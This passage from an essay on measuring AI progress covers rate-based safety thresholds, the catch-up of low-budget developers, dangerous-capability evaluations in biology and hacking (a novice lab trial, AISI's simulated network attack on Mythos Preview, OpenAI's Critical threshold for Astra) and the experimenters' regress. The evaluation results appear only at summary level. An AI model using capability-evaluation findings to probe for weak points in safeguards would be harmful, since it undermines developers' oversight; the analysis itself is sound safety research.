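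This would make progress look fast while the leading models were passing through that range, but it can't easily explain the fast growth that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. That growth was all above the range where Fithian found the scale to be uneven. Lewis's explanation could cover it, because a sharper set of long tasks would keep the slope steep. But he calls his evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could have produced the same pattern. Part of the 2024 bend may come from the tests, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

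### When a policy depends on the rate

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy sets a safety threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled in speed.

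A claim that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, on which every point stands for the same amount of improvement. If a company's models gained 10 ECI points in one year and 20 in the next, the rate of progress doubled on that scale. But if each point in the second year stood for half as much real improvement as a point in the first, progress didn't accelerate. More data about the same benchmarks wouldn't settle which description is right.

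METR also drew on other evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Some measures of progress don't depend on a chart's vertical scale, for example the date when a model first completes a particular task. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking such milestones directly and showing sample outputs from old and new models side by side. Lewis thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary, because people already know why they care about wages or unemployment, though AI's effects on them take longer to appear.

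### Rich and poor developers

The choice of scale also affects predictions about whether developers with small budgets will catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so each one's effective compute grows exponentially, but the richer developer's grows faster.

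Let $P(C)$ be the performance that a model reaches with effective compute $C$, and assume that $P$ is differentiable and never falls as $C$ rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the metric "meek" if the gap eventually closes, whatever the two growth rates:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for all } b > a > 1 \text{ and } C_0 > 0$$

Their first theorem states that every such metric with an upper bound is meek. In the proof, neither developer's score ever falls and both approach the same least upper bound, so the difference between them goes to zero.

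For a metric without an upper bound, the gap closes only if performance grows very slowly. If the growth is regular enough, the metric is meek exactly when $P(C)/\log\log C$ goes to zero. The double logarithm is the boundary because $\log\log b^t = \log t + \log\log b$, so the difference between the two developers stays constant at $\log\log b - \log\log a$.

METR's data provide an example of both outcomes. Fogelson and colleagues assume that horizons double every seven months, METR's original estimate, and that both developers start level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. With their growth rates, the developer on a fixed budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these values:

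| Years after GPT-4 | 50% horizon, growing budget | 50% horizon, fixed budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The gap in success rates widens to 46 percentage points and then shrinks to 8, while the gap in horizons keeps growing. The richer developer's lead in horizon also grows every year on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings. Fogelson and colleagues describe their results as stylized estimates, not forecasts. A horizon of 14,000 hours, about seven years of full-time work, is far beyond anything METR has tested.

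The poorer developer is 2.3 years behind the richer one after five years and 4.5 years behind after ten, whichever metric is used to measure the delay. Their success rates still converge, because four-hour tasks become easy for both.

Which gap between models matters depends on what they are used for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so a cheaper model will eventually do almost as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible, and will always have a reason to pay for the best model. A winner-take-all contest fits neither case, because a model with a tiny lead can win everything even when the scores have almost converged.

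## How does the choice of measure affect judgments about dangerous abilities?

The 2022 claim about emergent abilities alarmed safety researchers because it suggested that larger models could gain dangerous capabilities "without warning", as Schaeffer and colleagues describe the worry. If one model fails every hacking test and the next size up can break into company networks, testing the smaller model doesn't help its developer prepare for the larger one. Developers need warning because safeguards take time to build. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance estimates that teams of engineers spent months developing the filters companies use to catch requests about weapons.

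The artifact argument makes dangerous abilities look more manageable. If small models improve on a continuous metric while their pass-or-fail scores stay near zero, a developer can watch the continuous metric and prepare early. But the argument doesn't change when the harm begins. Some misuse causes harm only if every step succeeds, so a task-level measure is closer to the danger, though a continuous one may give earlier warning. In two cases from 2026, the two kinds of measure gave different impressions of the same models.

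### A laboratory trial with few successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with internet access only and one that could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks, and the main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks.

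Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. This is the problem of resolution again, since a trial of this size can't measure such a rare outcome precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

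The researchers had also set a milestone for each task before the trial began, as partial credit. The table gives the AI group's lead on the three core tasks (A to C) and a further task (D).

| Task | Lead in completing the task (percentage points) | Lead in reaching the milestone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +13.6 | +10.9 |
| B | −2.8 | +4.9 |
| C | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| D | +3.8 | +9.0 |

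None of these eight differences is statistically significant. On tasks B and C the two measures favour different groups, and the measure that favours the AI group is not the same on both tasks. Task C also shows that a milestone is a poor measure of partial success if people can complete the task without reaching it. The published rates imply that 14 people in the AI group completed the task, but only ten reached its milestone, which tested a different property of the sample.

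Hong and colleagues then divided the same four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had the higher pass rate at 21 of them, all except the final step of task B. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far into a task has passed its early steps, so a group in which more people start will tend to stay ahead. A statistical model of how far each person got is more informative. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

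The two measures give different results but don't contradict each other, because the step analysis suggests modest help and the completion result is too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, says that the lack of a significant gain on its "most demanding measurement" gives some confidence that there was no large effect, which is about as much as the completion result can support.

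The step scores were also flawed. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for task B. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the group's notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several items that included the right ones, and only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt. Four of those 33 used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

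The correction changes the explanation for the failures. Counting 12 successes out of 56 makes the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, but counting 12 out of 29 shows that much of the difficulty came earlier, when the AI's advice was often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more benefit. But their counts cover only people with AI, so they don't show whether the same correction would widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

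Results on a third kind of measure are much more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Answering questions is one part of laboratory work, so a score on them is also partial credit for the whole job. Many people seem to have expected more of this benefit to carry over to the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict Hong and colleagues' results. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate.

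### How big a jump was Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results in two ways.

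| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |

No earlier model had finished an attack, so the ability looked new when only finished attacks were counted. The best score measured in steps rose from 50% to 69% of the maximum. Because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway, the step count gave a warning that the count of finished attacks could not.

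That warning would have been hard to turn into a forecast. Suppose every step were equally difficult and the first failure ended the attempt. An average of 16 steps would then imply that Opus 4.6 should finish about 22% of its attempts. It finished none, though with only ten attempts that could be bad luck. The averages also don't show how uneven the attempts were. If three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached step 32 and the average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the gain in the average came from the attempts that finished, which suggests that a few hard steps kept the others from finishing.

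Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separately assessed the ability to find software flaws and the ability to exploit known ones. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

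The choice between partial credit and pass-or-fail scoring doesn't seem to explain this jump. Epoch AI attributes much of it to four sets of tests, two of which give partial credit. AISI's simulated attacks are scored by average steps, and ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for how much control a model gains over a program. The other two sets count only complete successes. The seven-month figure is less certain than the jump itself, because it depends on extending a straight line on an index whose vertical scale is partly set by convention.

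Several older benchmarks had not shown the jump, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on them. Some people concluded from these scores that the two models were equally good.

Epoch AI had no benchmark that was still hard enough to measure how well models find vulnerabilities, so it counted the serious ones that 21 organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Unlike a benchmark score, it measures real outcomes, but it also depends on how hard people look, and Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending.

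The maintainers of curl received one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The software had already been heavily checked, including with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model is a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them is uncertain and probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws are serious.

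Even completing an attack in a simulation does not establish that a model would cause harm in the real world. AISI points out that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, calls the model a real technical advance but says the alarmed response is "not substantiated by what we actually know" about its real-world effects.

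### From scores to a yes or no

Companies have to make decisions based on this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds called High and Critical for several kinds of dangerous ability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development.

The thresholds describe whole tasks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A model that completes 90% of such an attack does not meet either definition.

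The evidence OpenAI acts on is a matter of degree, though. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a model released that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

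Each exercise is pass-or-fail, but the share of exercises solved can rise gradually, and together the exercises serve as partial credit towards the much harder threshold. The scoring is also generous. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts would have a 93% chance of passing. This rule makes sense if an attacker can try repeatedly without getting caught, but it exaggerates what the model can do reliably.

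OpenAI made its first Critical decision in two stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench by then, and a perfect score is the same with or without partial credit. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the software flaws in the benchmark during training, so it also tested the model on 20 newer ones. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws into complete working attacks. These demonstrations are closest to what the threshold describes. Someone still had to judge that a browser and an operating system counted as "many" systems,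 since no benchmark score defines that word.

Google DeepMind (2025) uses a similar arrangement. It defines Critical Capability Levels, runs early-warning evaluations, and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to register progress short of the critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new levels an improvement but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

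### Acting on early signs

The main reason to act on partial progress is that waiting for proof may leave too little time to build safeguards. The METR post notes that companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. A company that waited for a trial to show a clear rise in completed tasks would start building safeguards when its models were already in use. Starting earlier would also give it time to make the safeguards less likely to block harmless requests.

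Missing a dangerous ability can also do far more harm than taking an unneeded precaution. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking when the chance of needing it is above one in 1,000. A model's partial progress on a dangerous task can be good evidence that the chance is that high, long before the model completes the task.

But acting on every early sign would produce many false alarms. According to METR's post, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial did not support reading that score as proof that beginners could now do the work. As models pass more of these tests, high scores stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones. False alarms also do harm, and OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending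 computer systems.

Measured ability is also only loosely related to actual harm, even when the test covers whole tasks. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in task completion therefore only about doubled the forecast risk.

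A score can improve while the danger grows. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that a model's harmful behaviour on a fixed test may become less frequent while each incident does more damage because the model is more capable. If the frequency halved and the damage per incident tripled every year, the expected harm would grow by 50% a year.

The amount of evidence a company requires should therefore depend on what it would do in response. The METR post separates the decision to start developing safeguards from the decision to switch them on. Partial progress is enough reason to start developing them, because this mostly takes engineers' time and a false alarm does little damage. Restricting what users can do should require stronger evidence, such as complete attacks or a controlled trial, provided the company can still tighten the rules later. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do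 that, because it can't take them back. If it is still unsure whether the model has a dangerous ability, it has good reason to wait, even if the model has failed every test of the whole task so far.

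## Is the dispute over metrics an experimenter's regress?

A company that won't release a model's weights until it knows whether the model is dangerous needs a reliable test. But people who disagree about the answer often disagree about the test too. Physicists had this problem around 1970, when Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported detecting gravitational waves and other groups with similar equipment found none. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that the physicists couldn't tell a good detector from a bad one without already knowing whether there were waves to detect. He called this circularity the experimenters' regress.

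### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses, such as a collapsing star, send out ripples in space called gravitational waves, which are extremely weak by the time they reach the Earth. In a doctoral thesis, Zuppone describes Weber's detector as an aluminium cylinder 1.53 metres long that weighed 1.4 tons. A passing wave would make the bar vibrate slightly, at about 1,660 cycles per second, and crystals would turn the vibration into a voltage.

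Heat makes such a bar vibrate constantly, so Weber ran two bars, one in Maryland and one in Illinois, and counted how often both signals rose above a threshold at the same time. To estimate how many of these coincidences were due to chance, he shifted one record in time, so that signals from real waves would no longer line up, and counted again. He found more coincidences without the shift and took the excess as evidence of waves.

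In 1969 Weber reported about seven coincident pulses a day. According to Allan Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), this was about a thousand times as many as calculations from general relativity suggested. Weber also reported that the signal peaked every 24 hours, when the detector was best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. This daily peak helped persuade other physicists to build detectors, although it should have made them suspicious. The Earth hardly absorbs gravitational waves, so the signal should have peaked every 12 hours, whichever side of the planet faced the galactic centre. The 24-hour peak later disappeared from Weber's results.

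Six other experiments failed to find the waves.

### A detector that nobody could check

To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists had to build a good detector and look. But a good detector is one that gives the correct result, which is a signal if there are waves and no signal if there aren't. So they needed to know whether there were waves before they could tell which detectors were good.

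Collins contrasts this with a type of laser that is also hard to build. In a 2016 chapter, Franklin and Collins recall a physicist who struggled to get a new one working despite having experience with such lasers and good contacts with experts. But there was never any doubt about whether it worked, because a working laser could vaporize concrete. The regress therefore arises only when an experiment takes so much skill that a failure might be the experimenter's fault, and people lack an agreed sign of success.

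Weber criticized all six negative experiments, and physicists who thought he was wrong also criticized five of them. Between 1972 and 1975, Collins asked scientists how they judged one another's work. Their answers included the size of a university, a colleague's past failures, personality and nationality, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's slides on this chapter of Collins's book. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whether findings in this field were valid.

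Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, because scientists may use personal criteria even when scientific ones exist. For example, a physicist may rely on a laboratory's reputation because checking its electronics would take months.

Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes a similar circle that historians have found in the 1660s. Christiaan Huygens built an air pump and noticed that a column of water purged of air stayed up in its tube even after he had pumped out the surrounding air. He thought this showed that the pump was good, but Robert Boyle thought that air left in the pump was holding the water up. After Huygens came to London, Boyle saw the effect for himself but still objected that nobody had used a gauge to measure the remaining air, which might be enough to support three or four feet of water.

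In 2015 the physicist Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump and found that purged water did fall, but only at a much lower pressure than ordinary water. He estimated that the old pumps left more than 0.15 atmospheres of air. That much pressure can hold up about five feet of water, so Boyle's suspicion was reasonable. Boyle and Huygens could have escaped the circle by measuring the pressure independently, but they lacked a gauge.

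### How the argument over Weber ended

Weber defended his results until he died in 2000, but most other physicists had rejected them by about 1975. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, argues that the negative results were ambiguous on their own, since a group that detected nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that it lacked skill. In his account, the dispute ended because physicists began to interpret their results in print as strong evidence against Weber. Richard Garwin of IBM was the first to do so without hedging, and others seemed to follow. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper saying they had looked and found nothing would have "sunk without trace".

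In 2016, the LIGO experiment announced that it had detected gravitational waves directly. This doesn't vindicate Weber, because the waves were far too weak to produce the pulses he reported. The question in 1970 was whether waves strong enough for his bars to detect were arriving several times a day.

### Could calibration have settled it?

Calibration seems to offer a way out of the circle. An experimenter feeds a known signal into an instrument and checks that the instrument registers it, without knowing whether the signal being sought exists. Weber's critics did this by applying brief electrical forces to their bars. (Franklin describes these as acoustic pulses, and Collins as electrostatic ones.) Their detectors picked up the pulses easily and seemed at least as sensitive as Weber's.

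Collins replies that calibration assumes the known signal affects the instrument in the same way as the unknown one. Nobody questions this for a voltmeter because "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage" (Collins, quoted in Boyd). But an electrical pulse pushes on one end of a bar, while a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar at once. One physicist made this objection at the time and tried calibrating with the changing gravitational pull of a small rotating bar instead.

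Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept electrostatic calibration. He could even have rejected the tests with rotating masses, since these measure the ordinary pull of a nearby object and not a wave from a distant one. By accepting calibration, Weber agreed to a limit on how he could interpret the results. Collins argues that this limit broke the circle, and that the test alone couldn't have broken it.

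Weber preferred to analyze the data with a nonlinear algorithm, which followed changes in the strength of the bar's vibration. His critics preferred a linear one, which also used the vibration's phase, or where the bar was in each cycle. Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at detecting short pulses like those used for calibration. But the nonlinear one found more coincidences in his own data, so rather than accept the linear algorithm, he concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses.

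In 1976 Weber and his collaborators reported long periods in which the nonlinear algorithm gave an excess of more than four standard deviations, while the linear one gave "essentially nothing" on the same data. They argued that a single strong pulse could push the nonlinear signal over the threshold several times, producing extra coincidences. James Levine, who worked with Garwin, replied that noise would produce extra coincidences in the same way, so the signal wouldn't stand out any better.

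### Franklin's reply

Franklin argued in a 1994 article, and again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, that physicists had good scientific reasons to reject Weber's claim. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They ran his algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. They also searched for the longer pulses he had proposed.

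Weber also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the bar, making his detector more sensitive than theory predicted. According to Franklin, Ronald Drever's group tested this for two months by sending in pulses too weak to detect, but none became detectable.

There were also problems with Weber's own analysis. A programming error had produced false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart, when no wave could have caused them. Physicists suspected that he adjusted his thresholds until he found a signal. Franklin and Collins quote one critic's secondhand account, in which Weber had twelve ways of processing the data and tried each with twenty thresholds. That makes 240 combinations. Chance alone produces an excess of at least three standard deviations about once in 740 tries, so 240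 independent tries would have a 28% chance of producing one. (The real chance would be lower, because the combinations used the same data.)

In 1976 Weber answered the charge about thresholds by showing that the excess persisted over a wide range of them. At one high threshold, he expected 62 coincidences by chance and reported an excess of 3.0 standard deviations, which would be about 24 more if chance coincidences followed the usual counting statistics. Franklin notes that nobody replied, because by then physicists no longer took Weber's claims about gravitational waves seriously. But Weber's defence wouldn't answer another charge, which Zuppone quotes Franklin as making, that he had chosen the algorithm because it gave a positive result.

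Collins replies that Franklin misread him. He says he claimed that the evidence didn't force Weber's critics to decide that Weber's detector was at fault rather than their own, not that the critics were irrational or that nobody could replicate an experiment. In their chapter, Franklin and Collins agree that the way scientists come to accept a result is partly social, but they still disagree about the case and how to study it. Collins worked mainly from interviews and Franklin from publications. Collins now grants that checks such as calibration are necessary for establishing a new phenomenon, but says they aren't sufficient "where dispute runs deep".

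Franklin has the better case on whether physicists were justified in rejecting Weber's claim. Several objections didn't depend on knowing whether waves existed. For example, it is a mistake to count a coincidence between recordings made four hours apart, whether or not waves exist. Collins may still be right that physicists needed a blunt public statement before they would consider the matter settled, since people can have good reasons for a conclusion and still hesitate to announce it.

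### An ancient argument about standards

Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters’ regress*, point out that Collins's circle restates an old argument for scepticism. The ancient Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus argued that people who disagree about what is true need a standard to settle the matter, but can't show that the standard is reliable unless they already know some truths to check it against. If they judge the senses by reason and reason by the senses, their reasoning is circular.

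This argument applies to any instrument, so it doesn't explain why physicists argued about Weber's bars and not about thermometers. The explanation has to come from what people in each case already agree on. To explain how scientists reach agreement, Godin and Gingras favour the answer of the "mitigated" sceptics, who gave up on certainty but thought that people could still reach well-supported conclusions.

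Livengood and Edwards (2019), in *Calibrating Chromatography*, give the example of Mikhail Tswett, who used a new technique, chromatography, to study chlorophyll in the early twentieth century. Other chemists doubted that the technique worked. Tswett showed that it was reliable for chlorophyll by appealing to facts about materials that chemists on both sides already accepted. According to Livengood and Edwards, he didn't need a theory of the technique or a standard calibration experiment.

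### Calibrating with the thing you want to measure

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is a harder case for Franklin's view that calibration is independent of the result. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes how physicists there calibrate their equipment using quantities they are trying to measure with it, such as the mass of the top quark, a heavy elementary particle. A better value for the mass improves the calibration, which allows a better measurement of the mass.

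Perovic agrees that it would be circular to calibrate the equipment with the value from the same measurement, but each round uses the best value from earlier rounds, as if physicists were building a series of steadily improving instruments. Perovic concludes that a close connection between calibration and measurement doesn't have to support Collins's argument. Physicists have theoretical and technical reasons for each adjustment, so they don't need social pressure to reach agreement.

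Boyd adds that the first round used values from the Tevatron, an older accelerator in the United States. She thinks this supports Franklin, because the later improvements initially depended on a separate instrument. But physicists also needed a reason to trust the Tevatron. Boyd uses a distinction from the philosopher Uljana Feest to separate the circle within one experiment from a regress in the strict sense, which is a chain back through earlier instruments. Calibration can break the circle, but it relies on signals measured with another instrument, which also needed calibrating.

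### The same circle with metrics

Metrics for language models can take the place of detectors in Collins's argument. To judge whether a metric is competent, we need to know the true shape of improvement as models grow, but we can only learn that shape from a competent metric. A good metric should show a jump if abilities emerge suddenly, but a metric that shows one is misleading if they develop gradually.

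Philosophers have extended Collins's argument to theoretical physics and computer simulation, but nobody seems to have published this comparison with the dispute over emergent abilities.

| | Gravitational waves | Emergent abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Are detectable waves reaching the Earth? | Do abilities improve suddenly as models grow? |
| The instrument | A bar and an algorithm for analysing its vibrations | A metric for scoring a model's outputs |
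| How a doubter explains a positive result | Noise, errors or selective analysis | A metric that gives no partial credit |
| How a believer explains a negative result | The linear algorithm misses long pulses | The smooth metric gives credit for things other than the ability |
| What the two sides share | Some of the data | In the main 2023 tests, all of the outputs |

Schaeffer and colleagues come close to circular reasoning when they treat the small number of BIG-Bench metrics that show jumps as evidence against real emergence. Someone who believes emergence is real could reply that those few metrics were the only reasonable ones. To answer this, they need a way to recognize a misleading metric without relying on whether it shows a jump. They have one for some metrics, because they calculated or simulated how the scores respond to a small, known change in the error rate.

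The words "mirage" and "evaporate" go further, suggesting that the smooth curve shows what is really happening and the jump is only an appearance. One reason to treat token probabilities as more basic is that the model uses them to write the answer that the metric then scores. They can therefore help explain an exact-match score, but that doesn't make them a better measure of whether a model can add.

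Wei's main argument isn't circular. He prefers exact match for arithmetic because people who ask for a sum want the right answer, which would be a good reason even if the curve were smooth. His argument is weaker when he treats the reversal in scores under chain-of-thought prompting as a sign of qualitative change inside the model, because he would first have to show that scores are good evidence of such changes.

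Wu and Lo's check of token edit distance on unscrambling words could also lead to circular reasoning. They wanted to forecast exact-match scores, and edit distance's poor correlation with exact match is a good reason not to use it for that. But concluding that edit distance is a bad measure of the ability would mean assuming that exact match is a good one.

The LessWrong reader accused Schaeffer and colleagues of looking at the curves and then choosing metrics that removed the sudden jumps. Franklin made nearly the same complaint about Weber, who he said had chosen the algorithm that gave him a signal. The complaint is weaker against Schaeffer and colleagues, because they had worked out in advance why exact match would exaggerate a gradual improvement.

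Both sides can also explain away new evidence. A sceptic about emergence can attribute a sudden drop in loss to gradual changes inside the network, and a believer can attribute a smooth score to many small jumps. Researchers have found examples of both, so either reply can be right. But someone who always gave one of these replies, without checking each time whether it was true, would be protecting a conclusion, as Weber did when he decided that the waves must come in long pulses.

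### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference is that nobody in the dispute over metrics doubts the other side's skill. Collins's regress arises because physicists could blame a negative result on a badly built detector or a careless experimenter. Schaeffer and colleagues scored one set of GPT-3's answers in two ways, and a computer can repeat that scoring exactly. Wei doesn't accuse them of miscalculating edit distance, nor do they accuse other researchers of miscounting correct answers. Later experiments that train new models do require skill and can fail to replicate, but the central disagreement of 2023 doesn't depend on them.

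The closest match in Weber's case is the argument over algorithms, because he and his collaborators also analysed the same data in two ways. But both algorithms were supposed to reveal a further fact, whether waves had shaken the bars. If one indicated waves and the other didn't, at least one was misleading.

The share of wrong tokens and the share of completely right answers can both be accurate metrics, even though the second changes more abruptly as models improve. No experiment could show which metric gives the true curve, because the two measure different things.

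Some of the dispute is therefore about what "ability" means. If Wei said only that large models suddenly start getting sums right, and Schaeffer and colleagues said only that the number of wrong digits falls gradually, they could both be right about GPT-3. Weber and Garwin couldn't have settled their dispute by rewording their claims, because they disagreed about whether Weber had detected gravitational waves.

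Schaeffer and colleagues also performed a kind of calibration. They applied a harsh metric to image networks that were improving gradually on another metric, much as a physicist sends a known pulse into a detector. Collins's objection applies too, since these networks may not improve in the same way as language models. Feest's strict regress also arises, because the researchers relied solely on another metric to know that the networks had improved gradually.

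Weber's critics used calibration to show that they would have detected his waves. The equivalent here is to check that a smooth metric would reveal a sudden change if there were one. The 2023 paper didn't run this check for edit distance or the Brier score. Later experiments found sudden drops in the loss on some tasks, so at least one continuous metric can show a jump.

Collins's account of how disputes end fits this one less well. The 2023 paper's blunt title and early abstract shaped many of the news reports, much as Garwin's forceful statement influenced other physicists. But there is no evidence that Schaeffer and colleagues wrote them for that purpose, and the dispute didn't end.

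The ancient argument about standards therefore fits the dispute better than Collins's version does, because it requires only a disagreement about which standard to use, not doubt about an experimenter's skill. But the comparison with Weber becomes much closer when the question is whether a network reorganizes itself suddenly as it learns. That process is hidden, and changing the definition of "ability" can't reveal whether it is sudden. Researchers have to choose which internal quantity to track, and if they trust a quantity only because it changes smoothly, or only because it jumps, they are in the same position as Weber with his two algorithms.

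## What could show that one measure is better than another?

Researchers can avoid Weber's position if their reason for trusting a metric doesn't depend on whether its curve jumps. The metric might suit a particular purpose, agree with independent measures, predict something people care about, or track a known mechanism inside the model. Without such a reason, researchers can start with a poor measure and improve it together with their theories, as physicists did with temperature.

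### What the measure is for

If people choose a metric for its purpose, Wei is right to prefer exact match for sums, and Schaeffer and colleagues are right to prefer continuous metrics for forecasting. For some concepts, matching the measure to the purpose may be the best anyone can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme have too many aspects to measure on a single scale, so people need several measures, chosen according to their goals. A language model's "ability" may be such a concept. But choosing a metric by purpose can't settle whether abilities emerge suddenly, because the two sides disagree about which metric would show it.

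Even a rough test for everyday engineering assumes something about the ability it measures. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI tests need an explicit theory of capability, discusses the objection that benchmarks are only tools for fast development. It replies that developers who use them this way still assume that some score differences matter and others are noise. For instance, a team that keeps a training method because it raised a score by one point has assumed that rewording the questions wouldn't have changed the score as much.

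### Independent measures that agree

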